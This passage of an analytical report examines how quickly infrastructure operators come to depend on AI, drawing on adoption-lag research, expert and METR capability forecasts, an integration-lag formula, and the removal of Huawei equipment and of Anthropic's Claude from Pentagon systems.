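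| Smart meters, Great Britain | A duty on energy suppliers | End of 2020 | About two-thirds by the end of 2024 | People can still read meters by hand |
| Electronic trading, United States and Europe | Competition, with some help from rules | None | Decades of slow change, then a few fast years | Many exchanges closed their floors |

Each of the three mandated technologies has taken more than seven years from the decision, and smart meters are still not finished. These periods should not be treated as the fastest possible, because the FAA deliberately gave aircraft owners almost ten years, and many of them used most of it. Completion dates also depend on the slowest operators, whereas removal may stop being an option as soon as a few of the largest operators depend on the technology.

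Trading is the only one of the four cases in which the older method largely disappeared. The mandated systems were added to existing operations, and their operators kept the drivers and the radar. Exchanges had to replace their floors because customers were leaving, and they could not afford to maintain both for long. Four cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that competition is more likely than a mandate to eliminate fallback capacity.

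AI is spreading through infrastructure mostly without mandates. Banks compete for customers much as exchanges do, so they could go from using AI to depending on it within a few years once a leading firm gains a clear advantage. A local electricity network usually has no competitor to lose customers to, and its regulator may let it recover the cost of a second forecasting desk through customers' bills. An estimate of three to seven years is therefore more believable for finance than for the grid.

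### What research on adoption lags measures

Economists have studied adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, in much larger samples than these four histories. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

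Newer technologies generally have much shorter lags. The average is 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. Digital technologies also tend to arrive faster than energy technologies of a similar age. Fink and colleagues date the invention of both electric cars and mobile phones to 1973, but the average lag is 37 years for the cars and 14 for the phones. AI software is a digital technology, but much of the equipment it would control is more like electric cars and tends to arrive more slowly.

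Lags are shrinking, but how quickly is much less certain. For a technology invented in 2022, the trend across all 31 technologies implies a lag of about eight years, while the trend for technologies invented after 1990 implies less than two. The recent trend relies on only three technologies, all generations of mobile network. Fink and colleagues measured these by how many people lived within range of a signal, so people without a phone still counted. A short lag on this measure shows that companies can build coverage quickly, but it does not show that customers depend on it.

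For most technologies, the adoption lag ends when use begins, and several forms of AI have already passed that point in the infrastructure of rich countries. In *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2010) found that adoption lags have become more alike across countries for newer inventions, but they found no such convergence in how intensively people use them. Two countries whose utilities start using AI in the same year could therefore end up with very different levels of dependence.

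Comin and Mestieri also cite earlier research showing that measures that include intensity of use do not follow a logistic curve. The share of operators using AI cannot exceed 100%, but the number of decisions each operator leaves to AI has no obvious limit. Economists in this field model intensity with a curve that rises steeply after a technology arrives and then grows steadily without levelling off. It can still make sense to fit a logistic curve to the share of operators that have crossed a defined threshold of dependence, but fitting one to the amount of AI in use would predict an end point that may not exist.

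### Is AI a normal technology?

Some researchers think these histories are a good guide to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic and social effects of AI will take decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the decision to use those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a business still has to change how it works. Electricity took nearly forty years to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

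Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical uses to spread especially slowly. They reviewed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still used statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which couldn't help a doctor who hadn't yet recognised the condition.

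This evidence applies to some parts of infrastructure better than others. A utility can check a demand forecast against actual demand every day, but it has far fewer chances to learn how an AI controller behaves in a major blackout. AI should therefore spread sooner in forecasting than in emergency control, and it appears to have done so, judging by the records of AI on the grid.

Using this argument to conclude that regulators have plenty of time is also somewhat circular. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation often enforces the limits on speed, and they want authorities to add rules as new dangerous uses appear, as happened with trading after the 2010 flash crash. If authorities hold off on regulating because they expect slow diffusion, they may remove one of its causes.

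In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They want to study the obstacles to that change and remove the unnecessary ones, unlike people who want to protect existing institutions from AI. If they succeed, the integration lag will shorten.

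A 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey also suggests that organisations adopt AI faster than they reorganise around it. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter had redesigned workflows around it. That redesign is roughly what separates stage two of embedding from stage one. McKinsey has an interest in this finding because it sells advice on reorganising companies, and the survey covers far more than infrastructure, but the gap is large.

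In the blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view for understating AI's impact but accepts their points about slow diffusion in safety-critical areas.

A more serious challenge is that software suppliers can add AI to products that operators already use, whereas railways had to fit new equipment to locomotives and tracks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument about the American military in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Patel thinks that language models probably do not have mission-critical uses yet, but expects contractors to use AI in building, maintaining and operating everything they sell. In one of Patel's examples, Anthropic's model Claude writes the code for the Amazon cloud services that the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon would then rely on Claude without having bought it, and Amazon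 might be unable to separate the two.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a product can reach everyone at once, but people still need time to change their work and learn what can go wrong. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same lag should occur in a control room whose software vendor adds an AI assistant overnight. Existing contracts can save the operator a year or more of purchasing, but the staff still have to be retrained and come to trust the new forecast.

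The answer is weaker when the supplier reorganises rather than the utility. If a software company lays off the engineers who understood its scheduling program and uses AI to maintain it, a utility that buys the program can become dependent on AI without changing anything in its own control room. Software companies usually reorganise faster than utilities. The histories of railways and aircraft offer little guidance here because they record what operators installed, and this dependence would build up at suppliers.

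People who work with industrial equipment often expect new technology to reach it several years late. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* quotes Anthony Young, chief executive of Bridewell, as saying that operational technology is always "five to 10 years behind" ordinary IT. Young gave this opinion at a press briefing, and his company sells security services for operational technology. He was also talking mainly about security controls, not AI. If the same gap applied to generative AI, and offices took it up in about 2024, it would become common in operational technology between 2029 and 2034.

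A delay of that length would give regulators several years to require a fallback before operators reorganised plants around generative AI. Regulators would have less time to influence purchasing, because operators may sign long contracts for control systems well before vendors switch on the AI features.

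## Expert forecasts, scenarios and extrapolation from AI capability

Histories of railways and aircraft cannot show how much AI will improve, so analysts also ask experts, write scenarios, or extrapolate trends in AI capability. Some of these forecasts can now be checked against what happened, and they include both overestimates and underestimates.

### RAND's ten-year assessment

In a 2024 RAND report for the US Department of Homeland Security, Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy assessed the risks that AI would bring to critical infrastructure over the next ten years. They asked how available the technology would be and what threats, vulnerabilities and consequences to expect. They also considered how the conditions around it would change, including technical maturity, demand, resources, legal and ethical obstacles, and how easily people could obtain the technology.

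None of the three questions concerns dependence. Gerstein and Leidy treated law as something that might slow AI down, and did not ask whether legal controls would become harder to impose as operators came to rely on it. They also drew on research about smart cities, where planners equip traffic signals, meters and other services with sensors and software. That research is useful for understanding what a new system could do, but probably less so for understanding how an existing control room becomes unable to work without one.

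Most of the findings, as summarised in NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)*, are hard to score. Gerstein and Leidy expected society to adopt AI widely, including in critical infrastructure. The British finance surveys and the uses of AI on American grids fit that forecast, but so would almost any outcome, because the forecast included no level of use below which it would have been wrong.

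Gerstein and Leidy's firmest prediction was that AI would "very likely" still be narrow, meaning able to do only particular kinds of task, at the end of the ten years, in about 2034. Two years in, "very likely" looks overconfident. The same general-purpose models now write code, run experiments and draft documents, which few people would have called narrow in 2024. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for its own staff. Gerstein and Leidy could still be right if "narrow" covers everything short of that standard, which the word is loose enough to allow.

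### What forecasting panels ask

Forecasting panels specify in advance how each question will be resolved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel, LEAP, which runs monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate forecasting) and the general public.

One LEAP question comes closer to measuring reliance than an adoption rate does. Experts forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist. The estimate used to judge the forecasts will come from a later edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study or from a similar study that an appointed panel selects. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reports that the experts, forecasting before November 2025, expected 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

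The first of these expert forecasts was too low. The St. Louis researchers put the share at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. If it kept rising at that pace, it passed 8% around September 2026, so the 2027 forecast will probably be too low as well.

Two small play-money prediction markets on the same question show how uncertain forecasts for the later dates are. Prices imply a midpoint of just under 10% for 2027. For 2030, the prices in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* imply a midpoint of about 24%, with a 15% chance that the share stays below 10% and a 20% chance that it exceeds 50%. A regulator who planned only for the 18% figure would ignore most of that range.

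Even a perfect forecast of assisted hours would be a poor guide to stages three and four. While the grid operator's forecasters check the AI's figures each morning, their hours count as assisted. After they retire, nobody works on the forecast, so those hours drop out of the statistic at the same time as the operator becomes dependent on the AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that other rounds of the survey have covered AI research, technology companies' hiring and the building of data centres. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also covers AI's overall effect on society and the arrival of human-level AI. None of these questions is about whether an operator could run a core function with its AI switched off. A question on this might be whether, during 2030,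 at least four of the seven regional grid operators in the United States will schedule a full day's generation without AI.

The wording of a forecasting question affects how its answers should be read. LEAP asked respondents what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid" and the rest "slow" or "moderate" would also answer 23%, while thinking it almost impossible that most of the panel will choose "rapid". After readers objected, the institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

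### The record of self-driving forecasts

Between 2015 and 2018, carmakers and technology companies made dozens of predictions about driverless cars that named a date, and most of those dates have passed. These predictions are the best available test of forecasts about AI in a safety-critical sector.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | First robotaxi rides in June 2025, with an employee on board |
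| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless cars in a high-volume ride service in 2021 | No such service; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Waymo, November 2017 | Driverless rides for members of the public within months | Open to the general public in the Phoenix area from October 2020 |
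| Waymo, March 2018 | Enough cars for a million trips a day in the early 2020s | Roughly 36,000 paid trips a day in spring 2025 |

Waymo and General Motors each launched a first service about three years late, a large error for forecasts of a few months and two years. Forecasts of mass use were much less accurate. Almost none of the use Lyft forecast materialized, and in 2025 Waymo was still providing less than 4% of the trips it had once planned for.

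Some of this was salesmanship, because companies wanted to impress investors and recruit engineers, and a cautious date like "perhaps 2030" would not have helped. Analysts had less reason to exaggerate, but they often made forecasts that nobody could score. Business Insider's research arm expected 10 million cars with self-driving features on the road by 2020, but its definition included cars that steer and brake with limited help from the driver. By that standard the forecast may well have come true, even though only hundreds of cars could carry a passenger with nobody at the wheel.

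Other forecasts are for dates still to come. In 2016 McKinsey estimated that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. The think tank RethinkX predicted in 2017 that fleets of driverless cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval. LEAP's experts expected driverless cars to make about 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2030, up from well under 1% in late 2024. Their forecast is more modest than the other two because ride-hailing is a small part of all driving.

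The gap between forecasts of capability and forecasts of deployment matters for infrastructure. A demonstration shows that the technology can do the job under favorable conditions. An operator then has to deal with rare events, insurance, maintenance, local rules and, in Waymo's case, the cost of a fleet. People who had seen impressive demonstrations treated these problems as minor.

### A prediction of failure by 2028

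In February 2026 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Gartner's analysts cited risks such as flawed updates and wrong settings in systems that control physical equipment, but they gave no probability or calculation, and no reason to expect a shutdown by 2028 rather than by 2027 or 2032.

Gartner's prediction has a deadline and a list of countries, which many predictions lack, but it has no usable resolution criterion. In July 2024, a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the failure was not in the machine learning. If the same thing happened in 2027, Gartner could say its prediction had come true, and a critic could just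 as reasonably call the failure an ordinary software bug.

A better version of the forecast would require an official investigation to name a misconfigured machine-learning system as the main cause of an outage that cut off at least a million customers for an hour. The outage would have to occur before 2029, but the forecast could not be settled until a year or two later, because such investigations are slow. The outage's length would be better evidence of dependence on AI than its cause, because an operator with working fallback capacity could switch the AI off and restore service quickly.

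### How ten scenarios lead to a closing window

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote ten scenarios of how AI might develop and found rapid change in all of them, whatever they had assumed about AI's capabilities. They compared this pace with the speed of legislation and concluded that the opportunity to set foundational rules is shrinking. Their main example is the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend.

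Agreement among these scenarios is weaker evidence than agreement among measurements, because the same team wrote all ten and any belief about speed that its members shared would show up in each. The scenarios are useful for finding rules that would help in many different futures, but counting how many of them include rapid change cannot show how likely it is.

Outside the scenarios, the researchers cite estimates that the computing power used to train AI grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together these give a 12- to 15-fold annual gain, or a doubling roughly every three months. This rate measures what goes into building models. Utilities' reliance on AI grows much more slowly, and the legislature's three years should be compared with that slower rate.

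The analysis gives no closing date or probability, although it recommends pairing scenarios with specific, quantified projections. It also contains two points against acting as early as possible. The researchers worry that the AI Act may have been premature and could commit institutions to the wrong path. They also suspect that countries may cooperate seriously on AI only after a bad incident. If so, some governance options are nearly unavailable now and will open later.

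### METR's trend in task length

METR, a research nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do without help, mainly through a metric called the time horizon. It pays skilled programmers and researchers to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

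An AI agent's reliability can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent based on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator could use such an agent safely for some jobs, but only after a good deal of testing to identify which ones.

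*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest figures on 20 November. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, 6.2 times as long, so reaching it would take 2.63 doublings, or 9.5 months. If the trend holds, a public model should complete month-long software tasks half the time by early September 2027.

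Forecasts of this measure have had mixed results. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had AI by late 2026 completing tasks that take people months. That was too fast even on METR's benchmark. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a forecast for the end of 2026, made when the best measured horizon was about five hours, with a median of 24 hours and a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours for the middle 60% of outcomes. The forecast looked too low when a new model reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, but the 27 hours in November is very close to the original median. The comparison is slightly unfair because METR has since changed its tasks.

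Long tasks are hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that task set. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size applies to the 27-hour horizon, the date for month-long tasks moves about four months earlier or later.

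### Adding the integration lag

A model that can finish a month-long software task is not yet running anything at a power company. To estimate when operators will rely on it, an analyst has to add the integration lag:

T = d × log₂(H_target / H_now) + L

T is the time until operators rely on AI for the task, d is the doubling time, H_now and H_target are the present and required horizons, and L is the lag. Nobody has measured L for AI in infrastructure, but two to six years is a reasonable guess. Most American utilities need more than a year just to get from pilot to full rollout, robotaxis are still uncommon six years after their first public service, and railways needed twelve years for a system they had to install jointly.

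With these numbers, T is between 2.8 and 6.8 years, or roughly three to seven. This third route to that range uses neither removal costs nor diffusion curves. The lag accounts for 72% of the total at the short end and 88% at the long end. If d were seven months, its average from 2019 to early 2025, T would rise by only nine months. The estimate therefore depends mostly on an assumption about organisations rather than on AI progress.

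The lag is no longer the main factor if the 27-hour starting point is wrong, and there are good reasons to think it is too high for infrastructure. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The people it times are new to each task, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. Power companies also need a success rate far above 50%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but it started at a twelfth of METR's level.

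Reliability improved much less. On the same curves, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time rose from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These estimates are crude because each month's curve is fitted to only two points, both far from the 80% level. Naam, using OpenAI's more detailed data and adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also estimated 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about nine for Google. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but only a little better at almost always finishing short ones.

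The table shows how much these choices change the result. The benchmark's 80% and 99% rows assume that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio for an earlier model. They also assume that METR's curve keeps its shape at high reliability, which METR has not tested.

| Evidence and success rate | Horizon in autumn 2026 | Doubling time | Years to month-long tasks | Total with a lag of 2 to 6 years |
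|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark, 50% | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 0.8 | 2.8 to 6.8 |
| METR's benchmark, 80% | About 7 hours | 3.6 months | 1.4 | 3.4 to 7.4 |
| METR's benchmark, 99% | About 16 minutes | 3.6 months | 2.8 | 4.8 to 8.8 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 2.6 | 4.6 to 8.6 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | 14.5 | 16.5 to 20.5 |

The last row is too uncertain to treat as a forecast, because seven months of data cannot support a fourteen-year projection and a single better model could change the doubling time completely. But its conditions look most like those in a control room, where work is messy and an agent that fails one time in five is already a nuisance. For uses of that kind, AI capability could easily be the slower part.

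### What would shorten the lag

Some forecasters expect AI to improve much faster than METR's trend because AI systems will do the research that improves them. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects this feedback loop to take off in 2027. The most influential recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong the case is.

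This dispute has a limited effect on the calculation. If month-long tasks became possible tomorrow, the estimate in the table's first row would fall by 9.5 months, to between two and six years. Fast AI progress brings the date much closer only if it also shortens the lag.

It could. A good part of integration is software work, such as connecting a new forecast to old scheduling programs, rewriting procedures and writing tests. If AI can do a share s of the work a times as fast, the lag becomes:

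L × (1 − s + s/a)

Suppose a grid operator would need four years to come to rely on a new AI system, and 40% of that time is software work. If AI did the software work ten times as fast, the total would fall to 2.6 years. Even if the software work took no time at all, the total would still be 2.4 years, because the operator would need as long as before to run the system through a hard winter, wait for contracts to expire, train its staff and satisfy its regulator.

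People who expect an intelligence explosion tend to think that s is much larger than 40%. An AI that could simulate thousands of winters convincingly might remove some of the waiting, and one that could run the control room unaided would make staff training unnecessary. If s is 80%, the four years shrink to 1.1. The value of s depends on whether the remaining steps are slow because they are difficult, in which case better AI will speed them up, or because people want time before trusting a new system with something that matters. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* took the second view after an earlier METR record, arguing that such a result would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. That seems right for a regulated utility, at least until a competitor or a neighbouring utility has run the system for some years without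 trouble.

A serious accident could also lengthen the lag by making regulators and insurers more cautious. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks.

Adding the two terms also assumes that operators wait for the capability before they start integrating AI, but many will not. A utility can install today's model, reorganise around it and replace it with a better one later, so that most of the lag has passed before the better model exists. Much infrastructure work also does not require a model that can complete month-long tasks. Models that predict electricity demand are already good enough, so their capability term is zero and the lag began when the operator started using the forecast. If a utility started in late 2023, a lag of two to six years ends between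 late 2025 and late 2029.

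## What removing an embedded supplier has taken

If operators are already coming to rely on AI, what authorities can still do depends heavily on the cost of removing it. Pendleton and colleagues warn that reversing course may become prohibitively costly, and in the reversal-cost formula, that cost compounds every year. In recent years, Britain and the United States ordered phone networks to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2026 the US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI models. These removals were slow or messy, but none has yet proved too expensive to carry out. The record is skewed, though, because governments rarely order a removal they think they can't afford.

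### Huawei in British mobile networks

In January 2020 the British government allowed the Chinese manufacturer Huawei a limited role in 5G networks. It changed its mind six months later, after its cyber security agency reviewed the effect of US sanctions on the company. The government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* set out the new policy. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020, and had until the end of 2027 to remove what they had already installed. An earlier ban on Huawei in the core, the most sensitive part of a network, stayed in place.

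BT and Vodafone had said they would need at least five years to remove Huawei equipment, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*, and ministers warned that the UK's ban would delay 5G by up to two years. The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027* put the expected cost at £2 billion, or about £30 per resident. BT estimated its share at £500 million, the Financial Times reported.

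The UK government took more than two years to make the policy legally binding. Its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced that 35 operators had received formal orders. Ministers moved the deadline for removing Huawei gear from the core from January to December 2023. According to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*, BT had blamed Covid-19 lockdowns for delays, and its chief executive had warned that rushing could cause outages.

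BT missed the December deadline. ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline* reports that BT's 2G and 3G services still relied on Huawei equipment. BT was about to switch off 3G, so new equipment for it would have been poor value. Its rival Virgin Media O2 said it had removed Huawei equipment from its core network, and Vodafone said it had never had any there.

Outsiders cannot tell whether operators will meet the 2027 deadline. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, January 2026) reported that the work was taking longer than expected and that 5G in London had fallen behind other British cities. Ofcom, the communications regulator, later told a requester that it did not hold information on whether the four largest operators had complied with each stage of the order (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom collects progress data for the minister, who decides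 whether operators have complied.

Two features of the British order probably kept it affordable. The ban on new purchases stopped operators from becoming more dependent on Huawei while they planned its removal, and the seven-year deadline let them replace some equipment when they would have upgraded it anyway. For hardware that wears out, a longer notice period can make removal cheaper, whereas in the formula waiting makes it more expensive.

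### A funding shortfall in the United States

Congress passed a law in 2020 to reimburse American carriers, many of them small and rural, for replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) $1.9 billion for the programme. Carriers first asked for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC accepted $4.98 billion of estimated costs as reasonable. The FCC could therefore offer 39% of approved costs, and only to carriers with two million customers or fewer, according to Converge Digest's *FCC prorates grants under Rip-n-Replace at 39%* (2022).

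Replacing 39% of a carrier's network doesn't make it secure. Some carriers began work with the money they had, but the shortfall caused repeated delays, as Broadband Breakfast reported, until Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the smaller carriers then received their full approved estimates and had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified that 53 of 126 projects were complete. Most of the others received extensions. Level 3, a larger company, got money for only about 30% of its estimated costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

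Carriers had completed only 13 projects by December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). They therefore certified three-quarters of the finished projects in the six months around the deadline. Full funding must have helped, and so must the firm deadline, as one did with aircraft position broadcasting.

The remaining obstacles are mostly physical. In the latest progress reports, 35% of carriers mentioned trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% permits or access to sites. Workers have to climb each tower, and in some places they have to wait for snow to melt. An operator replacing software would avoid most of these obstacles.

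The programme also shows how much the amount an authority will pay can change. Congress was willing to pay $1.9 billion in 2020 and $4.98 billion in 2024 for the same removal. The FCC (2026) repaid the loan in September, about 18 months after borrowing it, partly through an auction of radio spectrum. An analyst who took $1.9 billion as the limit would have wrongly concluded that the option of removal had closed.

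### The order to stop using Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the orders that followed on 27 February 2026. President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, but said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.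 The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military departments 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Davies would consider exemptions only for critical missions with no viable alternative. Contractors also had to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. A government contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* thought most contractors would find it very hard to certify that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chains.

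Claude was then the only advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems. It was also part of Maven, the contractor Palantir's platform for organising satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Officials fed this material into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, according to the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

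Claude was easier to replace than the work built around it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff delayed the switch because they preferred Claude or expected the dispute to end. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

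Many civilian agencies acted within days. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude and then, on 2 March, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Knowing those dependencies before the order came would have been more useful. An agency that can block a tool within a day is probably at stage one or early in stage two of embedding.

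Accounts of the Pentagon's progress in removing Anthropic's models conflict. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of technology, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so it's hard to say when Maven switched.

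If the Pentagon's statement is accurate, the removal took a little over seven months and ended about five weeks late. The contractor had estimated 12 to 18 months. Replacing only the model inside Maven may have required less certification than a new system would have. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but Palantir sells the platform, so its opinion is not independent. These accounts include no official cost figure.

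### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders on 26 March while the case continued, but said the Pentagon could still move to other suppliers. On 27 August, six months after the original orders, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The law used in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

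On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design or operation. The judges ruled two to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

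The Pentagon was the customer, so it could act before the courts had finished. A regulator that wanted private power companies to drop an AI supplier would first need legal authority over them, and might have to wait as long for it as British ministers did.

### Why replacing Claude did not reduce reliance on AI

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models. It had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Language models all accept ordinary text, so one can often replace another once developers have adjusted the prompts and tested the results. Although Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are not "plug and play", changing suppliers took months rather than years.

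The Pentagon also had advantages that other operators may lack. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, and Judge Lin found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. Staff could keep using Claude while they prepared its replacement. A utility that rents a model over the internet could suddenly lose access to it. Replacement also requires a suitable rival, which is less certain in a concentrated market like that for AI models in British finance, and changing suppliers would not remove a weakness shared by every available model.

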